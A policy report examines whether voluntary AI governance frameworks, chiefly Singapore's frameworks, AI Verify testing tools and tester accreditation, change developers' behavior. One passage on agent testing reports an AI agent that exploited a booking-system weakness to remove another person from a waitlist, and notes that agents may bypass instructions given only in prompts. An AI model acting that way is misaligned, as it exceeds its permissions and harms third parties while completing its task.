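# Whether Voluntary National AI Governance Frameworks Change Developer Behavior

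## What voluntary AI frameworks are, and how a change in behavior would show

A voluntary artificial intelligence (AI) governance framework is a set of recommended practices that a government publishes for building or using AI. Companies may adopt all of it, part of it, or none. Singapore published one of the earliest frameworks in January 2019 and has added to it several times since. The United States and Canada have their own. Officials can write and revise frameworks faster than statutes, and before they know what a good statute would contain. It is harder than it looks to find out whether companies then behave differently.

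Lawyers call these documents soft law. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant (2019) used the term for instruments that set substantive expectations which governments cannot directly enforce, a broad category that includes professional guidelines and private standards. From here on, this report uses the term only for rules or guidance that an authority issues or endorses and that carry no legal penalty for non-compliance. Using the broader sense, Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez later counted 634 AI programs published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. The public sector created 36% of the programs, and only about 30% of all the programs publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

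### Four instruments and whom they address

A developer is a company that builds AI models or systems, and a deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its own products or operations, whoever built it. A bank that trains and uses its own fraud detector is both.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* is a guidance framework, meaning it offers general advice that each company tailors to its own risks. The country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published the second edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, in 2020. It covers internal governance, human involvement in decisions, the management of models and data, and communication with the people affected. It is mainly for companies that deploy AI at scale, and it doesn't cover a firm whose office software simply gains an AI feature. Companies that adopt it must still follow existing law, but they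 can cite their adoption as a sign that they handled data responsibly. Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI covers development as well as deployment, according to Linklaters' *Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI 2024*. The 2026 framework for AI agents, systems that plan and act with some autonomy, is again for deployers, whether they built or bought their agents, according to Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA sets guardrails for agentic AI with new framework*.

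The American example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published this standard for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies may choose which items under each function to follow, and they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Two firms could therefore both truthfully say they follow the framework while accepting very different levels of risk.

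Canada's 2023 code on generative AI is a signed code, a list of commitments that companies sign. The responsible ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), published eighteen measures. Sixteen apply to developers of publicly available systems and six to "managers", the firms that operate those systems (roughly, deployers), with four applying to both.

AI Verify, also from Singapore, is a testing toolkit that combines technical tests run on the AI system itself with process checks, which are documented questions about how a company built or manages the system. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists application owners and developers, internal compliance teams and outside auditors among its users.

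Evidence that a framework changed deployers' behavior does not by itself show that it changed developers' behavior. If a hospital follows Singapore's 2020 framework and puts a doctor in charge of every automated diagnosis, the hospital has changed its behavior as a deployer, but the company that made the model may have changed nothing. Deployers can push their suppliers to change, for instance by refusing to buy untested systems, but that effect needs its own evidence.

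Companies that sign the Canadian code appear on a public list. But outsiders have no simple way to count adopters of the Singaporean and American documents, because a company can follow either one without saying so, or cite it without following it.

### A ladder of outcomes

"The framework worked" can mean at least five things. They are easier to understand in order and through a single example, an imaginary lender that uses a model to score loan applications.

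1. Endorsement: the lender signs the code, or announces that it supports the framework.
2. Written policy: it adopts a rule that staff must check every scoring model for different error rates across groups of applicants.
3. Changed practice: staff who did not run the check before now run it.
4. Changed system: because of what the check turns up, engineers retrain the model or withdraw it.
5. Less harm: the lender wrongly refuses fewer people.

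Each step can fail even when the ones below it hold. Endorsing a framework takes little effort, and people readily read too much into it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the industry minister, described the growing list of signatories as "a testament" to firms' commitment to implementing responsible AI. The list shows that companies were willing to sign but gives no evidence about implementation.

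The usual failure between policy and practice is decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy on paper but its daily work stays the same. An assessor who relies on documents can miss this. For example, one of AI Verify's process checks concerns telling consumers about an AI system, and the required evidence is an in-house policy on such communication. A company that produces the policy has answered the check honestly and reached the second rung. Vague wording makes the third rung even harder to judge. PDPC advises organisations to make AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair "as far as possible", but it is not obvious what a company would have to do, or stop doing, for an observer to say it had complied. Marchant lists such vagueness as a general weakness of soft law.

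A company's practices can change without changing its AI system. The lender's staff may run the new check every quarter and file the results, but never act on them. Or the check may find nothing wrong, in which case the model should stay the same. A researcher who looks only at models will then wrongly conclude that the framework did nothing.

The last step is the longest, because a retrained model may do better on the lender's test data but no better on real applicants. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in use, and that companies can oversimplify or game the metrics. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which developed AI Verify, gives no guarantee in *About artificial intelligence (AI)* that a tested system will be completely safe or free of bias.

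### Additionality, selection and the missing baseline

Even if a researcher finds companies on the third rung, the framework may have had nothing to do with it. The framework's effect is its additionality, a term from the evaluation of public spending for the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without the framework. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide*, a British manual for housing and local growth projects that has since been withdrawn, defines the term in much the same way. In work on its own voluntary programs, the American environmental regulator, the EPA, also counts changes that would have happened anyway, but less widely or less quickly. This broader definition matters for AI because a framework might bring forward by two years a kind of testing that most companies would have adopted eventually.

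A headline figure can be much larger than the change in behavior, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government publishes a framework and 20 of 100 firms that use AI join. A year later, a survey finds that 16 of the 20 test their systems for bias, and the government announces that 80% of participants test. But 14 of those 16 were testing before they joined. Only two more firms now test, which raises the rate among participants by 10 percentage points, from 70% to 80%. If nothing changed among the other 80 firms, the rate across all 100 rose by 2 points.

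A careless comparison with firms that stayed out is even more misleading. If 24 of the 80 firms that stayed out (30%) also test, compared with 80% of joiners, joining appears to raise the testing rate by 50 percentage points. But 40 of those points predate the framework, because the firms that joined were already more careful. This is a selection effect, the distortion that arises when companies that join a scheme already differed from those that did not.

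Even the two new testers may not have started because of the framework. If the number of outsiders that test had gone from 16 to 24 over the same year, their rate would also have risen by 10 points, and something that affected all the firms, such as a press scandal or cheaper software, would explain the joiners' rise just as well. But outsiders can read the framework for free too, and some of those eight firms might have started testing because of it. Comparing joiners with outsiders would then understate the framework's effect.

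This arithmetic requires a baseline of how many firms tested before the framework was published, and usually nobody collected one. NIST published its framework in January 2023 and left evaluating its effectiveness, including how to measure it, to future work.

Environmental policy has dealt with these problems for longer. Selection is sometimes part of the design. In the American "leadership" programs that Borck, Coglianese and Nash describe, a facility has to show that it already meets the entry criteria before the government will admit it. Self-selection can also produce results that look perverse. According to a trade-press report, Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides examined more than 30,000 firms and found that those outside voluntary environmental programs performed 7.7% better than those inside. This gap shows that membership is not a reliable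 sign of good performance, but it does not establish that joining made firms dirtier, because firms with a poor record may have had more reason to join.

Baselines were also a problem. In 1991 the EPA launched its 33/50 program, in which companies pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, but it measured progress from 1988, so plants could count cuts they had made before the program existed. Those plants are like the 14 firms in the example. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied the program using emissions data that plants were legally required to disclose, because companies' voluntary reports may be no more than greenwash. Researchers on AI have little mandatory disclosure to draw on. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, poor data, doubtful credibility and self-selection have led people to overstate how well voluntary programs work. There is no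 obvious reason to expect evaluations of voluntary AI frameworks to be free of this bias.

### Three answers to the question

One view is that frameworks do change practice, because many companies want to avoid causing harm but do not know what careful deployment involves, and a free, specific document makes it easier to find out. It also gives compliance officers something to cite when a product team is reluctant. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA updated its framework for AI agents in May 2026 with case studies of organisations that had used it. But companies also need incentives, and NIST concedes that using its framework will not by itself supply them. Marchant suggests they could come from insurers that make risk management a condition of cover, or from business partners that insist on certification.

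A second answer is that a framework has its effect outside the companies that adopt it, when its ideas spread to other governments (regulatory diffusion) or become legal duties or defenses (hardening). In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) see Singapore's influence in the AI guide that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations issued in 2024. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), traces requirements in the European Union's AI Act to ethics guidelines from 2019. If this view is right, a survey of Singaporean firms could find no change and miss the framework's main effect, which would come years later on companies in other countries.

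Skeptics answer that companies and states take part in the frameworks mainly to signal that they are responsible, whether or not practice changes. Some of the official language supports this view. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023) presents the code's commitments as something industry can sign "to demonstrate" responsible development. Allen and colleagues read Singapore's launch of its first framework at Davos as an announcement that the country was open for business, but also as a claim that it would insist on some minimum standards. Signaling can be honest. If the 14 careful firms in the example join so that customers can tell them from the rest, customers get accurate information even though no firm has changed its behavior.

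All three answers can be true at once. A company may sign for the publicity and then find that its own lawyers take the promise seriously, while a ministry abroad copies the text into a bill. The dispute is over how much each answer explains, and some kinds of evidence can show far more than others. The table lists the highest rung each kind can support, though individual studies often fall short of it.

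| Kind of evidence | Highest rung it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | None; it predicts when companies would comply | Depends on assumptions about their incentives |
| Lists of signatories | Endorsement | Signing costs little |
| Scored public documents | Written policy, plus any practice that leaves a public trace | An undisclosed practice looks like no practice |
| Companies' own reports in pilots and surveys | Changed practice or changed system, on the company's word | Volunteers, and seldom a baseline |
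| Experiments | Changed practice, in the decisions under study | Can show cause, but in an artificial setting |
| Technical tests before and after adoption | Changed system | Someone has to test before adoption |
| Outcome studies from finance and data protection | Less harm | A different industry with different incentives |
| Policy histories | None; they trace spread and hardening | Similar wording does not prove influence |

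## How Singapore's framework and testing tools work

Singapore has published three governance frameworks since 2019, along with checklists, testing software and, most recently, a program that accredits outside testers. All are voluntary, and none is limited to one industry. They differ in what evidence a company has after using them, which matters because outsiders need evidence to check the company's behavior.

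| Date | Instrument | What its user has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, revised 2020 | Model AI Governance Framework | Nothing fixed; the company adapts the advice |
| 2020 | Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO) | A completed checklist |
| 2022, since extended | AI Verify | A report of process checks and test results |
| 2024 | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | Nothing fixed |
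| January 2026 | Starter Kit for applications built on language models | Test scores, set against the company's own thresholds |
| January 2026, revised May 2026 | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Nothing fixed |
| July 2026 | Transparency guidelines for chatbots | A public information card |
| October 2026 | Starter Kit for AI agents | Test results and an analysis of the agent's logs |
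| October 2026 | AI Tester Accreditation Programme | For testing firms only: accreditation for 12 months |

### How much human involvement a decision needs

The original framework is based on two principles. Companies should make AI-assisted decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and they should put people's well-being and safety first when they design and use AI. *AI Verify*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, summarizes the practices that PDPC recommended in four areas. For internal governance, a company should give staff clear responsibility for AI, train them and report problems to management. In its operations, it should track where its data came from, keep training data separate from test data, and review its models regularly. It should also tell customers when it is using AI and offer them a way to have a decision reviewed.

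The remaining area, human involvement in decisions, comes closest to a procedure. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm from a wrong decision, then chooses among three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can take over. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone. A shop that recommends films can reasonably let the system act alone, because a bad suggestion does the customer little harm. A lender deciding on mortgages has reason to put a loan officer in the loop even if the model is seldom wrong. But PDPC attached no numbers to severity or probability, so two lenders that follow the framework could choose different arrangements for the same model.

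ISAGO, released with the second edition, is a checklist that companies use to compare their processes with the framework's recommendations. PDPC published a compendium of real examples alongside ISAGO.

The 2024 framework for generative AI is broader, with nine dimensions. Six concern how a company builds and runs a system: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, security, testing, and incident reporting. The other three are content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from), research on safety and alignment, and the use of AI for the public good. An ordinary deployer could not do some of these, such as safety research, on its own. IMDA has since turned the testing dimension into detailed technical guidance.

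For AI agents, IMDA went back to severity and probability. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the country's digital ministry, presents the framework as an extension of the 2020 one. IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), has four dimensions:

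1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. The company decides whether an agent suits the task at all, then limits the tools and data it can reach.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. It settles who is responsible for what, including among its suppliers, and marks the steps that need a person's approval.
3. Implement technical controls and processes. It tests the agent before deployment, releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it.
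4. Enable end-user responsibility. It tells users what the agent can do, and trains employees so that they can supervise it without losing their own skills.

The risk assessment in the first dimension is much more detailed than the 2020 version. An agent's mistakes do more damage if it can see sensitive data, change records, or take actions that are hard to undo. Mistakes are more likely if the agent plans its own work, if the task is complex, or if it reads untrusted material from the web.

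One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn these factors into rules. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether the action could be undone, and whether a human could realistically review it. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. The case is weak evidence that the framework changed the company's behavior, because any company that automates its IT support has good commercial reasons to keep the software away from its security settings.

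To counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without much scrutiny, IMDA also suggests that companies monitor how often human reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves 500 requests in a row, taking two seconds over each, is not really overseeing the agent. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA advises companies to build approval steps into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction that exists only in its prompt. This advice is easier to check than the 2020 advice to be fair and explainable as far as possible, because an auditor can look up the override rate, or tell the agent to do something forbidden and see whether the system stops it.

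### AI Verify, from checklist to report

AI Verify starts from 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth together with social and environmental well-being. AI Verify Foundation breaks each principle into outcomes. Each outcome has a process (the steps for a company to take) and the evidence that would show the company took them. The company then marks the check "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation.

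Under reproducibility, for example, one outcome is that the company keeps adequate records of the system's decisions. The process is to log every input and output and keep the logs for a reasonable time, and the evidence is the logs. This check is fairly demanding because months of logs are hard to fabricate. Other checks, like the one on communicating with consumers, require only an internal document. A "Yes" can therefore mean quite different things on different checks.

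Some processes call for a technical test. Explainability tests estimate how much each input contributed to the model's output. Robustness tests measure the model's accuracy before and after engineers add noise to the data. Fairness tests compare error rates between groups of people. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the toolkit packages existing open-source testing libraries and runs in the company's own computing environment.

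The name AI Verify suggests that somebody verifies something, so it is worth establishing what the tool covers and who judges the results.

The framework now covers both traditional and generative AI, and a label on each process shows which it applies to. "Traditional" mostly means models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, and the fairness metrics the Foundation lists are for those two kinds of model. Generative systems get different tests, mainly sets of standard prompts and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The first version, a 2022 pilot, could test a narrower range of model types and sizes.

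The tests for explainability, safety, robustness and fairness have no pass marks. The pilot had none either, though the Future of Privacy Forum reports that IMDA intended to collect thresholds for particular contexts as more companies used the tool. For now, the company judges its own results. In the safety tests for generative AI, for instance, the AI Verify Foundation leaves people such as the system's owner, product manager or risk team to decide whether the scores are acceptable.

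The report goes first to the company. In the pilot, the software produced a summary to help developers and owners interpret their test results, and a list showing whether the documents required by the process checks existed. The Foundation encourages companies to share such reports with users and relevant authorities, but companies decide whether to do so.

AI Verify does not require anyone outside the company to check the report. The pilot deliberately used self-testing so that companies could keep their code and data on their own premises, and they might well have refused to take part otherwise. Companies can hire outside auditors to validate their answers using the same framework. A company that runs every test, dislikes the results and does nothing with the report has still used AI Verify as intended.

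### A credit model goes through AI Verify

The compliance officer at the imaginary lender from earlier, whose model scores loan applications, begins with the process check on choosing a fairness metric. The outcome is a strategy for picking metrics that suit the system's purpose. The process is to consider using a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a suitable metric. The evidence is an internal document such as a procedure manual. A page in the lender's manual explains why the lender compares how often the model wrongly refuses people in different groups. The officer marks the check "Yes" and cites the page.

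The engineers then test the model for fairness. They need to know whether each person repaid, so they have the model score 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 each from groups A and B, as if they were new applicants. In group A, 800 people repaid their loans, and the model would have refused 80 of them, or 10%. In group B, 700 people repaid, and the model would have refused 126 of them, or 18%.

The report gives the two rates and the gap of 8 percentage points, but does not classify the gap as unfair, unlawful or too large. If group B had group A's rate, the model would have wrongly refused 70 good borrowers in group B instead of 126. The lender's staff decide whether to retrain the model, and the check is complete whatever they decide.

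The lender also chose the metric, and the choice matters a great deal. AI Verify Foundation lists at least a dozen fairness metrics as examples. Here are three of them, calculated for the same model and the same 2,000 borrowers:

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate (good borrowers whom the model would refuse) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 126 of 700 (18%) | 8 points |
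| False positive rate (defaulters whom the model would approve) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 75 of 300 (25%) | None |
| False discovery rate (defaulters among those whom the model would approve) | 50 of 770 (6.5%) | 75 of 649 (11.6%) | 5.1 points |

Judged by its false negative rate, the model is too hard on group B. Its false positive rate is the same for both groups. Its false discovery rate could support the opposite complaint, that the model is too lenient with group B, because more of the people it would approve in that group default. This is partly because fewer people in group B repaid in the first place. Each of the three metrics is defensible, so a cynical lender could calculate them all and report only the one with no gap. The manual page from the process check would make that harder, provided that the lender wrote it before running the test and that someone outside the team reads it.

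The lender makes two other choices that affect the result. It chooses which features to treat as sensitive, based on the law and its own values, so if it tests for gender but not nationality, the report won't cover nationality. It also chooses the test data, which includes only people it lent money to. If loan officers used to turn away good applicants from group B, those people have no repayment record, so the test leaves them out.

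The exercise still has some value. A lender that had never compared the two groups now knows that its model would have turned away 126 good customers, and it has both a business and an ethical reason to look into them. But a completed report is evidence only that the lender ran a test.

### Testing chatbots and agents

The Foundation offers a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for testing generative AI. (It is unrelated to Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models.) A user connects an application, picks a set of tests, and runs them. One set, for example, checks whether the application discloses private data.

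The guidance behind these tests is IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), where LLM stands for large language model. It is about applications and not the models underneath them, on the grounds that applications affect the public most directly. A bank's customer service chatbot is an application in this sense, even if the bank rents the model from an American lab. The Starter Kit covers five risks:

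- hallucination and inaccuracy, when the application makes things up or gets them wrong
- bias in decision making
- undesirable content, such as hateful or illegal text
- data leakage
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to get around the application's safeguards

Two pages of Moonshot's documentation, AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* and *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, still list four risks and leave out bias in decision making. A company that uses only those pages could easily miss the risk that matters most in lending or hiring.

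A company tests its application in three steps. It identifies the relevant risks and sets a threshold for each, runs the tests, and compares the results with the thresholds. It first tests the output, treating the application as a black box. If the output is poor, it tests individual components, such as the filter that screens users' messages, to find the cause. To test for bias, it can compare outcomes across groups, or change one detail about an applicant, such as gender, and see whether the recommendation changes. IMDA also has companies check that the application is still helpful, because a chatbot could avoid leaking information by refusing every question.

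Unlike the AI Verify tests, the Starter Kit has something like a pass mark, but each company sets its own. IMDA argues that no universal baseline could work, because a medical diagnosis application needs to be far more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries. This is a reasonable argument against a single baseline for all applications, but it doesn't explain why there could be no minimum for medical applications alone, or for chatbots that give financial advice. IMDA does recommend some ready-made benchmarks, and in January 2026 it was still developing several about Singapore's facts and laws. It recommends none for bias, because each use has its own definition of fairness.

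Agents need different tests because they can complete a task while behaving badly. When IMDA announced its agent-testing guide in October 2026, its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited an agent in Australia assigned to book a gym class. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the agent completed its task could easily have missed this. Testers who follow the guide therefore also examine which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes four steps: identifying risks, designing tests, analyzing the results and logs, and monitoring and retesting. IMDA consulted more than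 20 deployers and testers on the guide, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* compares the July 2026 chatbot information card to a medical label. The card is for deployers whose chatbots serve customers or the public, and it involves no testing. It explains what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. IMDA strongly encourages at least one substantive statement on each of these four topics, such as a warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should verify important answers. "We take safety seriously" would not count as substantive. Deployers should also show a short safety statement and a link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot.

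Anyone can read the card, unlike an AI Verify report. A researcher could check which chatbots available in Singapore have a card, which cards answer all four questions, and which are out of date. IMDA wants deployers to state their own safety commitments so that the public can hold them to those commitments. Checking whether the statements are true is much harder, because a deployer may describe how well its safeguards work without publishing any scores, and it need not vouch for details about a supplier's model that it cannot verify. Several companies, including Google, Meta and the Singaporean bank DBS, have said they intend to use the guidelines as a reference over the following 12 months, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026). That wording doesn't commit them to publishing a card.

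### Whether accredited testers amount to outside checking

Third-party assurance is testing or review by an organization independent of both the developer and the deployer. Companies in Singapore could already buy it but had no easy way to tell competent testers from bad ones. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that participants in a 2025 testing pilot suggested an accreditation framework. The government announced one in May 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). On October 14, Ng named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

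The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, explains its criteria for accrediting testing firms in *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. It checks a firm's testing services against guidelines such as the Starter Kit and looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again. It covers specific competencies, so a firm accredited for one kind of test may not be accredited for another.

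The program moves Singapore's system toward outside checking. Developers have an incentive not to look too hard for problems in a product they are about to launch. Outside testers have less of this incentive, and accredited ones must also document their findings well enough to keep their accreditation. A hospital buying an AI application can trust an accredited tester's report more than the vendor's own.

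The Foundation accredits testing firms but does not certify the systems they test, and no company has to hire one. Testers also depend on the companies they assess for business, so a tester known for harsh reports may lose customers to a more lenient one. Financial auditing has long had this problem despite much stricter rules. The testers are also fairly close to the people who write the guidance. PwC and Knovel contributed to case studies in IMDA's framework for agents, and Resaro gave feedback on the chatbot guidelines. This may simply reflect how few people in Singapore do this work, but it is a reason to make the test results public.

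The program also leaves gaps in coverage. Before the launch, the Foundation described it as being for firms that test generative AI applications. The lender's credit model is a traditional one, so the lender would learn little from accreditation about how well a firm could test it. An assessment also applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test, so it does not cover an update the developer makes a month later.

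The biggest limitation may be that companies set their own thresholds. Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers questions about loans, and decides that 95% of its answers must be accurate. It hires an accredited firm, which measures 93%. Any customer or business partner who sees that result has more reason to believe it than a figure from the lender's own engineers. But the lender can improve the chatbot, lower its threshold to 90%, or launch anyway, and the Foundation does not require it to tell anyone which it chose.

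## Why a company might follow a rule it is free to ignore

A company that follows a voluntary framework pays for staff time and testing and may launch later, although no regulator would punish it for ignoring the framework. Most research on why companies follow voluntary rules concerns pollution. Delmas and Terlaak, in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, name three motives: reducing their regulatory burden, building new skills before their competitors do, and showing customers that they behave responsibly. Two other explanations matter as much for AI. Members of a program may share a good reputation that non-members cannot use, or a company may adopt a rule because people expect it to have one, without changing what it does. The five explanations differ on which companies change and when, so researchers can partly tell them apart with evidence.

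### A lower cost of knowing what to do

Some companies behave badly because they don't know what good practice is, and guidance can help them. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) distinguishes firms that break environmental rules out of ignorance from firms that evade them on purpose.

Suppose that by comparing error rates across groups, a lender would find good customers it now turns away and earn $30,000 from them. Running the comparison costs $20,000 and working out how to do it costs another $25,000, so the lender doesn't bother. A free government guide cuts the second cost to $5,000, which lowers the total to $25,000 and makes the comparison profitable. If the comparison earned the lender only $15,000, the guide would make no difference, because running it would still cost $20,000. Guidance alone therefore spreads only practices that benefit the company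 itself. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, apply the same condition to the spread of best practices through trade associations.

If this explanation is right, companies should change even when no customer or official can see them do it. Companies that read and understood the guidance but still did nothing would be evidence against it. It is less certain that the least informed companies would change most, because a company may need some expertise to use a guide at all. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 chemical facilities in which an industry code had the most influence on firms that already had some environmental program.

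### What a badge is worth

Buyers can rarely see how carefully a company tested its AI system. They can judge by a badge, such as a certificate, a place on a public list or a privacy seal on a website, but only if careless companies find the badge too expensive to get.

Suppose a badge brings a firm 100 in extra business. Complying costs a careful firm 40, because it already does most of what the badge requires, and costs a careless firm 150. Claiming the badge without complying costs either firm 5, for a press release and a web page.

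| Choice | Careful firm gains | Careless firm gains |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and claim the badge | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 150 = −50 |
| Claim it without complying | 100 − 5 = 95 | 100 − 5 = 95 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 |

If someone reliably checks every claim, firms cannot make false ones, so careful firms earn the badge, careless firms stay out, and buyers can trust it. If nobody checks, every firm, even a careful one, makes the false claim because it earns 95 that way and only 60 by complying. Buyers can then no longer use the badge to tell which firms comply, and once they realize this they will stop paying extra for it.

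Imperfect checking can still deter false claims. A false claim is worth 95 minus the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the cost to the firm of being caught. A careless firm stops lying only when the expected penalty exceeds 95. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the cost of being caught must exceed 950. If it is one in two, the cost must exceed 190. Real compliance is worth 60 to a careful firm, so it prefers to comply once the expected penalty exceeds 35. When the expected penalty is between 35 and 95, careful firms comply and careless ones lie, so a badge changes some companies' behavior even though buyers can't rely on it.

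Under soft law, the penalty for breaking a rule must come from lost customers, bad publicity or general laws against deceiving consumers. If firms join a voluntary framework to signal their quality, those that join should already have been better than the rest, and buyers should favor them. Evidence that careless firms join as readily as careful ones would weaken this explanation.

Potoski and Prakash identify another benefit, a shared reputation. They treat a voluntary program as a club whose good name each member can use without diminishing it for the others. Outsiders cannot use it. Their example is ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a facility's environmental effects. Setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. In return, members got a name that regulators and business partners recognized. Ford required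 its suppliers to have the certificate, and one plant manager reported flying an ISO 14001 flag outside the plant.

A shared name also gives each member a reason to cut corners, because the other members bear most of the damage to the name. A club therefore has to police its members. It also loses value if everyone joins, since membership then distinguishes nobody. The theory predicts that companies will behave better in programs that control who may use the name than in programs open to anyone. It would be weakened if members behaved no better under strict control, or if their conduct got worse after they joined. Most of Singapore's instruments offer little of the benefit of exclusive membership because they have no members to exclude, but the accreditation of testing firms does provide it.

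### Acting before the law does

Companies may also act voluntarily, hoping to avoid a law. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled agreements that firms join because of a threat of legislation. In the subtitle of their article *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), they raise the question of whether such agreements are good or bad for the environment.

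A developer may adopt voluntary testing to make a binding law less likely. Suppose a proposed AI law would cost the developer 200 and has a 30% chance of passing, for an expected cost of 60. The developer would pay up to 60 for testing that was certain to stop the law. If testing only lowered the chance to 10%, it would be worth 20% of 200, or 40, so a program costing 35 would be worthwhile. If the bill's chances fell to 5% for an unrelated reason, such as an election, even stopping it for certain would be worth only 10, and the developer would have no reason to keep paying 35.

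The effect should therefore fade when the threat does, though perhaps not completely. A company that has already bought logging software may leave it running because it now costs almost nothing. Companies will probably first drop measures with high running costs, such as regular outside testing.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how voluntary action can prevent a law from being passed. Campaigning is costly for consumers, so companies need only improve enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to a consumer group and a successful campaign would cost it 20, for a net gain of 30. If companies voluntarily provide improvements worth 35, the law would add only 15, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the group doesn't campaign. The group gains 35 instead of 30, but the companies have done less than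 the law would have required.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals as membership in conservation groups rose. They used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. This is reasonable evidence, but members of these groups are also customers and neighbors, so some of the effect may have come directly from them rather than from the threat of regulation.

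A company has less reason to adopt the testing program when many companies face the same law. Suppose the law would cost each of ten identical developers 200. If all ten adopt the program, the chance of the law falls from 30% to 10%, so each spends 35 on testing and gains 40. But each developer's own testing lowers the chance by only 2 percentage points, which is worth 4 to it. Every developer would therefore rather free ride, saving the 35 and letting the others prevent the law. If all ten reason this way, none of them tests.

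Free riding doesn't always destroy voluntary action. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that faces a tax unless it meets a collective target, and finds that some firms still have an incentive to take part. A threshold can produce this result. Suppose the government will lower the chance of the law to 10% only if at least eight of the ten developers test. Once exactly eight have joined, any one that quits saves 35 by not testing but loses 40 because the law becomes more likely, so all eight stay. The other two benefit without testing. Very large companies also have more reason to act alone, because the law would cost them more and politicians watch them more closely.

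If the threat of regulation drives behavior, voluntary effort should rise as bills advance and fall when they fail, and large companies should move first. Steady effort after a threat had clearly ended would be evidence of another motive. But researchers have to establish that there was a threat, and the existence of a voluntary program doesn't show that. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may offer technical help and good publicity because political opposition has made anything stronger impossible. A company that knows this has no regulation to avert. The American arrangement for testing new AI models, by contrast, is voluntary in name but backed by export controls.

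### Adopting the rule and keeping the habit

The idea of decoupling, a gap between a company's policies and its daily work, comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued there that organizations adopt many offices, programs and procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Adopting them makes an organization look legitimate, helps it survive, and can protect it from claims of negligence.

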